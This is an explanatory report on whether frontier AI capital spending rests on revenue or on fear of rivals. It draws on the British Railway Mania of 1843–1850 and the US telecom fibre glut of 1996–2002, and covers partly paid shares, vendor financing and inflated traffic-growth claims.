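# Is Frontier AI Investment Sustained by Revenue or by Fear of Falling Behind?

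## Two explanations of AI spending and how to tell them apart

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the computing capacity that companies build to train and run them. Four US hyperscalers, companies that build data centres on the largest scale, pay for much of that capacity: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook and Instagram). In *Follow the CAPEX*, the newsletter writer Fitzgerald (2026) puts their capital spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Three of them spent more cash that quarter than their businesses brought in.

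One common explanation for AI spending is that paying customers will cover the cost. The other is that companies, and the governments behind them, fear what would follow if a rival got ahead. Both are consistent with spending and sales rising together, but they differ on what would end the spending.

### Four terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings and chips. The company pays upfront but deducts the cost from its profit gradually, over the asset's useful life. Alphabet, for example, generally assumes that its servers last six years, so if it spent $6 billion on servers, it would report a cost of $1 billion a year.

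Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Meta's operations brought in about $32.8 billion and its capital expenditure was about $34.9 billion, so its free cash flow was about −$2.1 billion. Meta still reported an operating profit of about $13 billion that quarter, because it will deduct most of the cost of its new equipment from profit in later years.

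Annualised revenue is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, multiplies the last 28 days of usage charges by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters column quoted by Willison (2026). The sum was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, but Anthropic had booked only $17 billion in the third quarter and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). These figures are all correct. The annualised one is higher because Anthropic is growing fast and has only just reached that pace. Accounting choices also distort comparisons between companies. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and counts the provider's cut as an expense, while its rival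 OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Depending on the accounting method, OpenAI's annualised revenue in the autumn of 2026 could appear as $50 billion or $70 billion (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026).

A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease computing capacity in future years, and the buyer often has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. Anthropic's latest filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Its customers have promised far less. Many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

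### Where the money comes from

The revenue explanation depends most on money from AI customers, including businesses that pay by usage and people who subscribe. Businesses that pay by usage supplied about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Profits from older businesses also fund AI spending, but they are not always easy to separate from AI revenue. Meta mostly sells advertising rather than computing, so its return on AI comes through better-targeted advertisements. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of its advertising income Meta would have earned without AI.

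Investors and lenders cover what is left. Phillips (2026) observed in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta could meet a shortfall by drawing on its more than $82 billion in cash and securities, issuing a new class of shares, or selling bonds. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) expected the size of the investment to push firms from operating cash towards debt, with private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers rather than banks) playing a fast-growing part. Some of this debt does not appear on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, a later BIS analysis, describes separate vehicles that borrow to build data centres, an arrangement it calls "shadow borrowing".

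Governments can buy AI services, lend money, take shares, or provide a backstop. A backstop is a promise, explicit or merely expected, to cover losses or keep a company funded.

If an investor puts $10 billion into an AI lab and the lab spends it on cloud computing, the cloud company books $10 billion of revenue, even though no user of AI has paid anything yet. When the investor is the cloud company itself, this is vendor financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer. Amazon, for example, sells computing to Anthropic and also owns part of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon had $53.4 billion of non-operating income, most of it from gains on its investments, chiefly the one in Anthropic (*Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, 2026). A cloud company's sales are therefore good evidence of demand only to the extent that one can trace them to somebody who pays for the AI out of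 their own income.

### Revenue and strategic fear

On the revenue explanation, a company builds because it expects sales to repay the cost. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout*, give a simplified condition that those sales must meet each year:

AI revenue ≥ C/L + O + rK

Here C is capital expenditure, L the useful life of the equipment in years, O the annual running cost (power, cooling, staff, maintenance), K the company's invested capital, and r the annual cost of that capital. Suppose a data centre costs $60 billion, lasts six years, costs $6 billion a year to run and must earn 10% on its capital. In its first year it needs $22 billion in sales to cover $10 billion of depreciation, $6 billion of running costs and a $6 billion return on capital. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after four years, the required sales rise to $27 billion, even if customer demand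 stays the same.

The other explanation, which this report calls strategic fear, is that a company builds because a rival's lead would cost it more than a poor return would. Suppose the same data centre will probably lose $20 billion over its life, but a company without it has a one-in-four chance of losing an older business worth $200 billion. Not building then carries an expected loss of $50 billion, so it is rational to build. This reasoning depends on building removing the danger, which is doubtful when every rival responds by building more.

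For a single company, avoiding a loss is equivalent to earning a return, so the two explanations are the same. They differ for the industry as a whole, because new sales add to what it earns, whereas defensive spending by four companies may leave all four with the customers they already had. Wang and Chen draw a similar line when they ask whether AI capex creates additional cash flow or only preserves a competitive position. They regard the hyperscalers' spending as partly defensive, since a company that holds back may lose corporate customers and partnerships with model developers, and they warn that defensive spending can still destroy value. They do not estimate how much of the spending is defensive.

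A company's fear of falling behind differs from a government's mainly in its limits. A company can lose no more than it is worth, and it has to fund its spending from profits or from shareholders and lenders, who may refuse. A government worries about military and economic security, which have no market price, and it can tax and borrow on a scale no company can match. Its fear may therefore persist even when AI sells badly. Outsiders can easily confuse the two fears, because a company that wants public money has good reason to talk about foreign rivals. What its executives say about another country is weak evidence of what drives the company's budget.

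Revenue and fear can both drive the same budget. Sales might justify the first $100 billion of a plan, and fear of a rival might drive the next $50 billion. Executives' statements seldom separate the two. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, has made a revenue argument, calling the present moment "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and forecasting growth of more than 40% a year in the company's cloud business in both 2027 and 2028. But he also said that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, and that the world does not allow it. That could mean that customers will not wait that long, which fits the revenue explanation, or that competitors will not, which fits the fear explanation.

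Companies' fear of falling behind also depends on expected revenue, because a rival's lead is dangerous only if the market it would capture is worth having. A poor year of sales weakens only the revenue motive if companies still believe the market will eventually be valuable. If they stop believing that, both motives disappear, and only states' fear of falling behind one another might remain.

### What each explanation predicts

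The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when sales disappoint. The table lists these predictions, which are the basis for judging the historical cases.

| If sales disappoint | Revenue | Fear between companies | Fear between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cuts | Companies whose own sales fall short, weakest order books first | Companies that run out of money; richer rivals build on | Private companies may cut; governments make up part of the gap |
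| How soon | At the next budget, as far as contracts allow | After a main rival cuts, or when funds run out | When the rivalry eases or the legislature stops paying |
| If credit tightens | Projects with firm customers go on at a higher cost; the rest stop | Companies draw on savings, older profits and new shares before they cut | Governments offer loans, orders or a backstop |

In practice, these signs are harder to read. A company that wants to stop spending may have to keep paying for years because of its compute commitments, and from outside this will look like determination to keep investing. A cut can also have nothing to do with demand. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because, according to Fitzgerald, outside suppliers had delivered capacity late.

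Tight credit is the hardest sign to interpret, because a company without money stops building whatever its motive. The BIS analysis of shadow borrowing lists several ways trouble could spread: the vehicles that own data centres may struggle to refinance their debts, private lenders may all pull back at once, and creditors may call on guarantees. Any of these could halt a project that had customers waiting, so the order of events matters. If companies cut spending while they could still borrow, that supports the revenue explanation. If they kept building despite poor sales and stopped only when lenders refused, fear is the more likely motive, though over-optimism about future sales would produce much the same record. Distinguishing fear from over-optimism requires other evidence, such as what managers wrote to each other at the time, or whether they matched a rival's project even though they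 expected theirs to lose money.

The current boom does not yet let us tell the two explanations apart. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. While revenue grows this fast, a company responding to customer demand and a company afraid of its rivals will both build as fast as they can.

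### Bubbles, overbuilding and technical failure

People often use the word "bubble" for three different problems. In a share-price bubble, prices rise beyond what future profits can justify, and buyers keep them there because they expect to resell for more. Overbuilding happens when companies build more physical capacity than they can sell during its useful life at prices that cover its cost. A technology fails when it does not do what its builders expected.

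These can occur separately, although EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) notes that the first two usually arrive together. It illustrates overbuilding with the American railroads, which borrowed heavily to build new lines until they had more bonds to sell than investors would buy. The trains ran well, but many railroads went bankrupt, one of the largest banks in New York failed with them, and the panic of 1873 followed. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, makes the same point about Britain in the 1840s, where enthusiasts correctly predicted what railways would do for the economy but misjudged what railway shares would earn. EconoFact also describes a "profitability bust", in which a technology delivers real gains but users keep most of them and suppliers cannot recover their investment. Its remark in December 2025 that income from AI software was still quite limited no longer holds,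 but a profitability bust can occur whenever sales are small relative to the cost.

So whether AI works, whether investors earn a return and whether the money keeps coming are separate questions. Companies can overbuild because they misjudged demand or because they were afraid to build less, so overbuilding alone does not show which was the cause.

Wang and Chen's study is the fullest attempt to explain how to diagnose an AI bubble, and it concludes that no single test can settle the question. They treat a price as the sum of a fundamental value, which future cash flows support, and a bubble component. Nobody can observe the fundamental value, and an analyst who estimates it from profit forecasts can change the answer greatly with small changes in margins or in the useful life of equipment. Statistical tests for explosive prices avoid such forecasts, but they cannot distinguish a bubble from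 a business that is itself growing explosively, such as Anthropic, whose revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on the year before. Measures of public excitement reflect real news as well as hype. The payback condition ties the question to physical investment, but it requires assumptions about how long chips last and how fully customers use them.

Wang and Chen propose to combine all of these and apply them separately to each layer of the industry, from chips and cloud services to AI labs and small application companies. As of May 2026, they conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They judge revenue to be solid among the leading infrastructure firms, and valuations to be more fragile among private AI labs, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They designed tests but did not run them, so this conclusion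 is their interpretation of other people's evidence. It also predates the quarter in which three of the four hyperscalers had negative free cash flow. Even if someone ran all the tests, the results would not show why companies build, because the tests measure prices, moods and returns. Evidence about motive has to come from what companies and governments did once sales fell short.

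## British railways, 1843–1850

The Railway Mania of the 1840s gave Britain a dense railway network, but railway shareholders lost heavily. Private individuals supplied almost all the money, so if fear of falling behind drove the building, it came from rivalry between companies rather than between states.

### From good harvests to peak construction

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. A railway boom followed in the mid-1830s, smaller than that of the 1840s. Its lines opened during a long depression and paid meagre dividends at first, but returns later improved. In *This time is different*, Odlyzko (2010) describes this boom as wildly speculative but profitable for investors. People who remembered it therefore had some reason to keep their shares when prices fell in the 1840s.

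Good harvests in 1843 and 1844 helped end the depression, and interest rates were low. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, reports that passenger receipts at the ten largest railways rose 41% between 1843 and 1846, while their mileage grew by only 25%. Receipts per mile therefore rose, and dividends went up.

New companies rushed in. Each needed an act of Parliament, mainly to get the power to force landowners to sell. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) counts 91 miles of railway authorised in 1843, 805 in 1844 and 2,700 in 1845. Only about 2,000 miles had been in service at the start. For a time a Railway Board advised Parliament on which lines would make a sensible national network. Parliament ignored about a third of its recommendations, and the board ceased to exist in July 1845. That autumn promoters were preparing an estimated 1,263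 new railways.

By then the market had already turned. The railway share index in Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, nearly doubled between early 1843 and 8 August 1845, then lost 18% by the end of November. The harvest was poor, potato blight had appeared and interest rates had risen. The flood of new schemes also made investors expect more competition and lower dividends. Yet Parliament authorised more miles in 1846 than in any other year, and construction did not peak until 1847. The table combines Odlyzko's mileage with figures from Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*

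| Measure | Peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | August 1845 | 66% lower by April 1850 |
| Miles authorised | 4,538 in 1846 | 1,354 in 1847; 8 in 1850 |
| Construction | 6.7% of GDP in 1847 | 4.7% in 1848 |
| Dividends, as a share of capital paid in | 7.0% in 1847 | 2.7% by the end of 1850 |

In 1847 investors put about £44 million into railways, when the national budget was about £50 million. About twice as many labourers were building the lines as there were soldiers in the British Army, according to Odlyzko.

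### Partly paid shares

Construction could keep rising for two years after share prices fell because investors had already promised the money. Most new companies sold partly paid shares. The buyer put down a deposit, usually about a tenth of the full price, and owed the rest in instalments, called "calls", which the company demanded as building went on.

Suppose an investor subscribes for a £20 railway share, paying a £2 deposit and owing the other £18. If investors come to expect a fully paid share to be worth £22, then, ignoring interest, her partly paid share is worth £22 minus the £18 still owed, or £4. She has doubled her money. If she had paid the full £20 at the start, she would have made 10%.

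Losses grow in the same way. If the expected value of a fully paid share falls from £20 to £19, a share on which she has paid £2 is worth £1. Suppose the company then makes two calls of £3 per share. She has to pay another £60 for her ten shares, and still owes £12 on each. If the expected value of a fully paid share has by then fallen to £12, her shares are worth nothing, although she has put £80 into them.

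In *Bubbles and Leverage*, Campbell (2010) found that new railway shares in 1845 beat the market by an average of 107% on their first day of trading. Had buyers paid in full, the gain would have been about 7%, or less if holders of part-paid shares could walk away from later calls for payment. At the end of 1845, the 186 new railways on the London market had a total share value of £158.0 million, of which investors had paid in £15.6 million, or about 10%.

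Shareholders could stop paying calls, but doing so was risky. Under an act of 1845, a company could sue a shareholder who was two months late with a call, or begin to confiscate the shares. Some early railways preferred confiscation. By 1843, the Cheltenham and Great Western had taken back about 1,800 of the 7,500 shares it had issued because of unpaid calls. Campbell also found that investors defaulted more often when a call exceeded what the share would be worth after payment, at least if they had had four months or more to pay. The promise to pay was therefore more binding than an option but less binding than an ordinary debt, and like a compute commitment today, it kept investment going after the enthusiasm had gone.

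The calls came mostly between 1846 and 1848. Shareholders who lacked the cash had to sell either the share being called or another one. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that the called share did worse than the railway index by an average of 9.7 percentage points in the week of the call. Over five weeks the gap was 4.7 points, so about half of the fall was temporary. This comparison leaves out the fall in the index itself as investors sold other railway shares to raise money.

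It is less clear whose savings the calls drained. Popular accounts blame the boom on widows and clergymen who knew nothing about shares. In the lists of original subscribers, Campbell and Turner found that women and clergymen had pledged only 1.2% of the capital, against 30.7% from merchants, and that the top 4% of investors had pledged half. But the list covering the peak of the boom named only people who had subscribed £2,000 or more, so it missed small investors. Subscribers could also sell to others. The surviving registers of the Great Western Railway show that many people bought shares after February 1845 and still held shares three years later, when most of them were probably facing a loss. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely than merchants to be in that position. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned York and North Midland shares issued at £50 that had once traded at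 £120. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20, and she doubted they would pay a dividend.

### Defensive building

The new companies had no territory to defend. Their promoters hoped for profits from traffic or a quick gain on the shares, and local merchants and manufacturers wanted better transport. The argument that fear of rivals drove investment depends on the established railways, which had business to lose.

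In 1843 the London and South Western owned the only railway between London and Southampton, an 80-mile route. By 1850 a passenger could instead travel 56 miles on the Great Western to Basingstoke and the last 32 on the South Western, a journey only eight miles longer. With a short extension, the Great Western could compete for most of a fare that had previously gone entirely to the South Western. This was new revenue for the Great Western, but much of it came from passengers who were already travelling by rail, so it did not all add to the industry's total.

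Campbell and Turner measured how common this had become. They entered the railway timetables of 1843 and 1850 into a computer, removed each stretch of line in turn, and checked whether passengers could still complete their journeys by rail. In 1843, 67% of stretches had no substitute, but by 1850 only 18% of those stretches still had none. The alternatives were realistic on long journeys. For trips over 100 miles, the best one added about 11% to the distance.

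Campbell and Turner then considered two scenarios in which the established companies built no new lines. In one, the companies stayed as they were in 1843 while competitors built all the new lines, and in the other, they merged. In both, they would have faced more competition than they actually did in 1850. The companies that would have been most exposed to competition without expansion also expanded the most. Campbell and Turner liken this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. It might have been best for the established railways if nobody had expanded, but once others were expanding, each had reason to do the same.

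*The Economist* described the motive similarly in 1848, writing that companies had undertaken few of the lines for their own merits and had mostly wanted to head off a threatened rival. The historian William Jackman, whom Campbell and Turner quote, found that companies commonly sought branch lines that could only lose money, because they feared losing more if a competitor owned them. The data-centre example in the previous section illustrates the same reasoning.

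The study's main weakness is its assumption that somebody else would have built the lines. That is plausible for many routes, given the number of promoters and a lenient Parliament. It is much less certain for the branches that nobody expected to be profitable, since a newcomer would have had no older business to protect by building them. Campbell and Turner also point out that larger railways earned higher returns on capital in 1850, which they take as a sign that expansion was a sound strategy. But they had full profit figures for only 17 companies, and a large railway may have done well because it already owned the best main lines. They also cite a contrary estimate for the York and North Midland, whose older network returned 10.1% on shareholders' capital in 1850, while the part added during the boom returned −0.3%.

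McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, rejects their conclusion. Established railways carried out most of the expansion, and McCartney argues that they also began it, in 1843 and 1844, before the great rush of new companies. McCartney stresses shareholders' interest in new shares as a motive, rather than customer demand or fear of falling behind. Railways paid for new lines by offering new shares to existing shareholders, whose high returns depended on these offers. A shareholder could therefore support a line to get the new shares, regardless of what the line would eventually earn.

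A company that moved before the rush of 1845 cannot have been responding to it, though it could still have feared its established neighbours, which were already able to enter its territory. Fear probably explains a good deal of what the established railways built, especially where they were most exposed to rivals, but nobody has worked out how many miles they would have built without it.

### Whether investors should have known better

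Andrew Odlyzko and Gareth Campbell disagree about the investors who funded the boom. Odlyzko considers it a collective delusion. Construction cost about 50% more than projected, revenue was 30–40% below forecast, and running the trains took about 50% of revenue instead of the expected 40%. Official projections had put profit at only about 7% of capital, compared with 10–15% in the 1830s. Investors expected more, believing that the specialists who estimated traffic were too cautious.

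These errors multiply. A line expected to cost £100 and earn £7 a year after running costs needs about £11.70 in revenue if those costs take 40% of it. If revenue falls 35% short, running costs take half of it, and the line costs £150, it earns about £3.80 a year, or 2.5% of what it cost. The railways' average dividend at the end of 1850, on old and new lines together, was 2.7%. The revenue shortfall may not all have come from bad forecasts of demand, since two railways sharing one town's traffic would each have fallen short even if the forecast of total traffic was right.

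Odlyzko bases his charge of irrationality on the industry as a whole. Investors planned to expand the network from about 2,000 miles to more than 20,000 in roughly six years, and there could not be enough traffic to pay for it. He argues that anyone could have worked this out by the middle of 1846. Dionysius Lardner made the main point in a widely read survey that October, but investors carried on.

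Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but otherwise rational. He compared the dividend yields (dividend divided by share price) of established railways with those of large companies in other industries for each of 417 weeks. On yields alone, the railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 of those weeks. The difference disappeared once he allowed for each company's actual dividend growth over the next few years. Share prices reflected the near future quite well but the more distant future badly.

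Shares in the new railways are harder to judge because the railways had not yet opened and paid no dividends. Campbell calculates that even at the peak, with the calls still owing added in, these shares were priced at no more than 18% above the full cost of buying them. An eventual dividend of about 5.3% would have matched the return on non-railway shares, before allowing for the greater risk and the years without income. Established railways were then paying about 7%, and the new ones promised an average of 7.9% in their prospectuses.

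This is a good but limited defence of the prices investors paid in August 1845. They valued railways consistently with other companies, given the dividends they expected, but that doesn't mean they had good reason to expect established railways to keep paying 7% while the network around them grew to several times its size.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because their best evidence comes from different years. Odlyzko considers the case for irrationality conclusive only from mid-1846 and weaker for 1845, when the planned network was smaller. By mid-1846 the share index was already well below its peak, so his argument applies best to people who stayed confident in 1846 and 1847, while Campbell's applies best to those who bought during the rise. Even in the later years, continued payment is poor evidence of continued confidence, because shareholders who had lost faith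 in a line still owed the calls on their shares.

Some historians have suspected fraud instead. *The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) examines a theory that wealthy Londoners, helped by the government, used the boom to swindle middle-class investors in the provinces. Some companies did falsify their accounts, most famously those of George Hudson, the "Railway King". But Campbell and Turner found that directors of established railways had pledged 15.3% of the capital for new lines. Members of the committees promoting new railways had pledged 18.5% of the capital in the schemes they were promoting and 32.4% of the capital in all schemes, and their choices did no better than other people's. Insiders running a swindle would be unlikely to pledge so much of their own money to it.

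### What ended the building

Falling share prices in late 1845 stopped most new promotions but not the lines already under way. Shareholders kept paying calls on their shares month after month through 1846 and 1847, while the new lines earned nothing.

Credit then tightened, and in the autumn of 1847 the British financial system came close to collapse. The panic eased only after the Bank of England received permission to break the law and lend. A parliamentary committee listed heavy railway investment among the causes of the crisis, so the boom had helped to raise the railways' own borrowing costs. Railway construction continued on a very large scale, but it fell from 6.7% of GDP in 1847 to 4.7% in 1848, so Odlyzko's view that it was little affected seems too strong.

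In October 1848 several leading railways announced that they would not go ahead with much of their planned construction. *The Economist* reported this and remarked on the same page that few lines had been built for their own merits. By then it was also noting that recently opened lines had made little or no profit. The deepest dividend cuts came in 1849, when Hudson's accounts were exposed and share prices approached their lowest point.

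The near-simultaneous cuts by several large companies are consistent with defensive building, because a railway can safely drop a line meant to block a rival once the rival has dropped its own. But by October 1848 the shareholders were exhausted and the new lines were known to be disappointing, and either could have led to the same announcements. The end of the boom is therefore weaker evidence of motive than the pattern of which companies had expanded. It does show that money can run short before the full extent of disappointing sales is known.

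The losses on British railways emerged over about four years. The US panic of 1873 was quicker because debt set it off. American railroads could no longer sell all their bonds, and a bond requires fixed payments whether or not trains are full, so a railroad that could not borrow again could fail at once, along with a bank that had backed it. British railways borrowed too, but they depended much more on shareholders. A company can cut its dividend without going bankrupt, and a British railway could keep making calls on its existing shareholders when nobody wanted to buy new shares.

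### What was left

Ordinary shareholders did worst. Their dividends recovered slowly in the 1850s and never came near their old level, even during a brief boom in the 1860s. Many established companies had bought or leased smaller railways by guaranteeing the owners a fixed dividend, and had also borrowed at high rates. They had to pay the guaranteed dividends and the interest before paying their own ordinary shareholders, so people who had sold a railway or lent to one usually did well.

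The public gained many more stations and lower fares. The number of stations in the timetable rose from 353 in 1843 to 1,480 in 1850. Passenger numbers rose by 180% during the 1840s but passenger receipts by only 109%, partly because competition had pushed fares down in every class. The lines open in 1843 and those authorised over the next five years came to almost 12,000 miles, about 60% of which existed by 1852. Many of the new lines ran through thinly populated districts or duplicated older routes. Odlyzko (2016) accepts that the process was wasteful, but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because so few people at the time understood how railways would affect the economy.

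## US telecom networks, 1996–2002

In the late 1990s American telecom companies built far more long-distance capacity than they could sell, even though internet traffic was roughly doubling every year. They relied heavily on debt, and many went bankrupt soon after their sales fell short. British railways, by contrast, had raised money mainly from shareholders, whom they could call on for more.

### What set off the building

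The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the local telephone monopolies to competition. Newcomers could build their own networks, rent parts of the existing ones or resell the old companies' service. Hundreds entered the market, just as the internet was becoming a commercial business. Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, told a Senate hearing in July 2002 that investors had flooded the industry with money and that companies had taken on huge debts to build nearly identical networks (Senate Commerce Committee, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*, 2006).

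John Legere, chief executive of the network builder Global Crossing, cited an early 2001 *Wall Street Journal* report that put the industry's bank borrowing since 1996 at more than $1.5 trillion and its bond sales at over $600 billion. A lot of money went into takeovers, mobile licences and foreign ventures. Much less went into fibre-optic cable. *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025), a post on the blog of the engineering society IEEE ComSoc, puts spending on cable at over $100 billion between 1998 and 2000. Before adjusting for inflation, that is about half of what the four hyperscalers spent in the third quarter of 2026.

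The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom* blames the FCC, which it says was determined to crowd as many firms as possible into the industry and did so by giving newcomers cheap access to existing networks. This could explain why many local carriers failed, but the worst glut was in long-distance and undersea cables, which the newcomers built themselves. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) argues that technological and regulatory changes together made forecasts of the industry's future highly uncertain, and the forecasts turned out to be badly wrong.

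### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The best-known claim about demand was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. This estimate came from UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance links between smaller networks). *Growth in the "New Economy"* (Galbi, 2000), by an FCC economist, traced how the claim spread. A 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi cited it, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in April 1998. By 2000, former FCC chairman Reed Hundt was writing that all data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999.

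UUNET measured its growth by multiplying the bandwidth of its links by their length, so extending a 100-mile route to 1,000 miles at the same speed counted as tenfold growth. On a network engineers' mailing list in 2010, Odlyzko added that from 1997 to 2001 UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network. Others took them to mean traffic on the whole internet.

Odlyzko worked at AT&T's research laboratories during the boom and estimated internet traffic himself. In *Internet growth*, he writes that traffic did double every three or four months for a short time in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it roughly doubled each year, by which he meant growth of 70% to 150%. His evidence was partly circumstantial, because most internet providers kept their figures secret. A joint study by J. P. Morgan and McKinsey, which drew partly on his work, also estimated growth of about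 100% a year, while the consulting firm RHK estimated 200%.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in one year and almost 2,000-fold in three, compared with eightfold in three years if it doubles annually. If traffic doubled annually, a company that planned for the faster rate would have expected about 250 times the actual traffic by the end of the third year. The table compares the claim with the estimates, including a traffic series reproduced in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018).

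| Basis | Growth over three years |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | about 2,000-fold |
| RHK's estimate of 200% a year | 27-fold |
| Series in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, 1997–2000 | 15-fold |
| Odlyzko's estimates for US backbones, December 1997 to December 2000 | 8- to 9-fold |

Simple arithmetic could have disproved the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated that traffic growing at that rate from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have increased about 17 million times. Each of the world's roughly 500 million internet users would have needed 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most had modems that managed at best 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day. James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, still cited the claim to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that fibre supply could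 not keep up with demand.

The builders also applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network. Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* reports that the internet used only about 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks at the end of 1997. Telephone calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, while companies' private data lines used the other 45% and were growing by 40% a year. At those rates, with internet traffic doubling yearly, total demand would rise about fourfold in four years, which matches Odlyzko's later estimate for 1997 to 2001.

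### How capacity outran demand

Over the same four years, US companies increased their long-distance fibre mileage about fivefold, and better optical equipment let each fibre carry about 100 times as much data. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold. Most of this growth came from dense wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data. Companies could connect the equipment to existing fibre without digging it up. By 2002 one fibre could carry 80 streams of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps), or 800 Gbps in all, while traffic on all US internet backbones combined averaged about 300 Gbps.

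Equipment improved so quickly that supply grew much faster than spending. Galbi's figures for transatlantic cables show costs falling rapidly, though some of the cables were still under construction when he wrote.

| Cable | Year of opening | Cost | Capacity | Cost per Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-8 | 1988 | $360 million | 0.5 Gbps | $744 million |
| TAT-12/13 | 1995 | $756 million | 23.2 Gbps | $32.6 million |
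| Atlantic Crossing (Global Crossing) | 1998 | $850 million | 61.9 Gbps | $13.7 million |
| Level 3 | 2001 | $600 million | 247.7 Gbps | $2.4 million |

Level 3 could thus recover its construction cost at less than a fifth of the unit price that Global Crossing needed for a cable only three years older. Even if traffic had grown as fast as the builders hoped, owners of older cables would have struggled to recover their costs.

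An index of bandwidth prices on one trading exchange fell about 63% between October 1998 and July 2000. But such exchanges handled only a small share of sales, and Galbi found that most customers' prices had hardly fallen since 1995. The shortage was in the "last mile", the connection from the long-distance network to a home or office. Legere said that sending a signal from London to New York cost Global Crossing a fraction of what a local company charged to carry it the last stretch within Manhattan. In mid-2002 only about 14 million of the 65 million American households that paid for internet access had broadband, and the rest could not have used much long-distance capacity at any price.

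Many in the industry believed that new capacity would create its own demand. The Swiss academic network SWITCH provided a small test of this in December 1998, when it tripled the capacity of its badly congested link to the United States. Traffic rose quickly for a short time and then returned to its usual growth, which averaged 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. Capacity on the link grew by 165% a year over the same period, so the network used a shrinking share of it.

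By December 2002, long-distance transport had become so cheap that a buyer could have paid for all US backbone traffic with about $2 billion a year, by Odlyzko's estimate. Global Crossing, which also had other lines of business, had been paying about $600 million a year to service its debt, according to Finextra's *Global Crossing files for Chapter 11*.

### Sales without customers

Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel helped to hide how few paying customers the new networks had by lending carriers the money to buy equipment from them, a practice called vendor financing. A manufacturer that lent a new carrier $100 million for switches could report the sale immediately. If the carrier later failed, the manufacturer lost most of the money, but by then its investors had treated the sale as evidence of demand for a year or two.

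In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that sold high-speed internet access. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. PBS's *Boom and Bust* covered the auction of Winstar's property and described the company as one of hundreds that failed.

Carriers also bought from one another. Global Crossing sold other companies long-term rights to use its cables and bought similar rights from them at about the same time. Such swaps can help both companies complete their networks, but they can also add to reported sales without bringing in any outside money. Legere told the Senate Commerce Committee that the swaps were a small part of the business and had nothing to do with its failure. Investigators were examining the company's accounts at the time, so he had an obvious interest in saying this, but the company's debts and falling prices were enough to explain the bankruptcy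 without the swaps.

Even ordinary sales often depended on investors. Internet start-ups bought a great deal of bandwidth with money raised from investors, and carriers lost these customers when they could raise no more. Deals between AI suppliers and AI labs today make it similarly hard to tell how much of the demand comes from users.

### Global Crossing and WorldCom

Global Crossing was founded in 1997. The next year it went public and opened its first Atlantic cable. It built a 101,000-mile network in 27 countries and took on more than $8 billion of debt to build and run it. At the height of the boom, investors valued the company at almost $50 billion, according to Information Age (2002).

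Legere said that going into 2001, analysts still expected demand to absorb any spare capacity within a year or two. By mid-2001, customers had started to think there was too much capacity and to put off buying in the hope of lower prices, which made prices fall faster. Many of these customers were other carriers with money troubles of their own.

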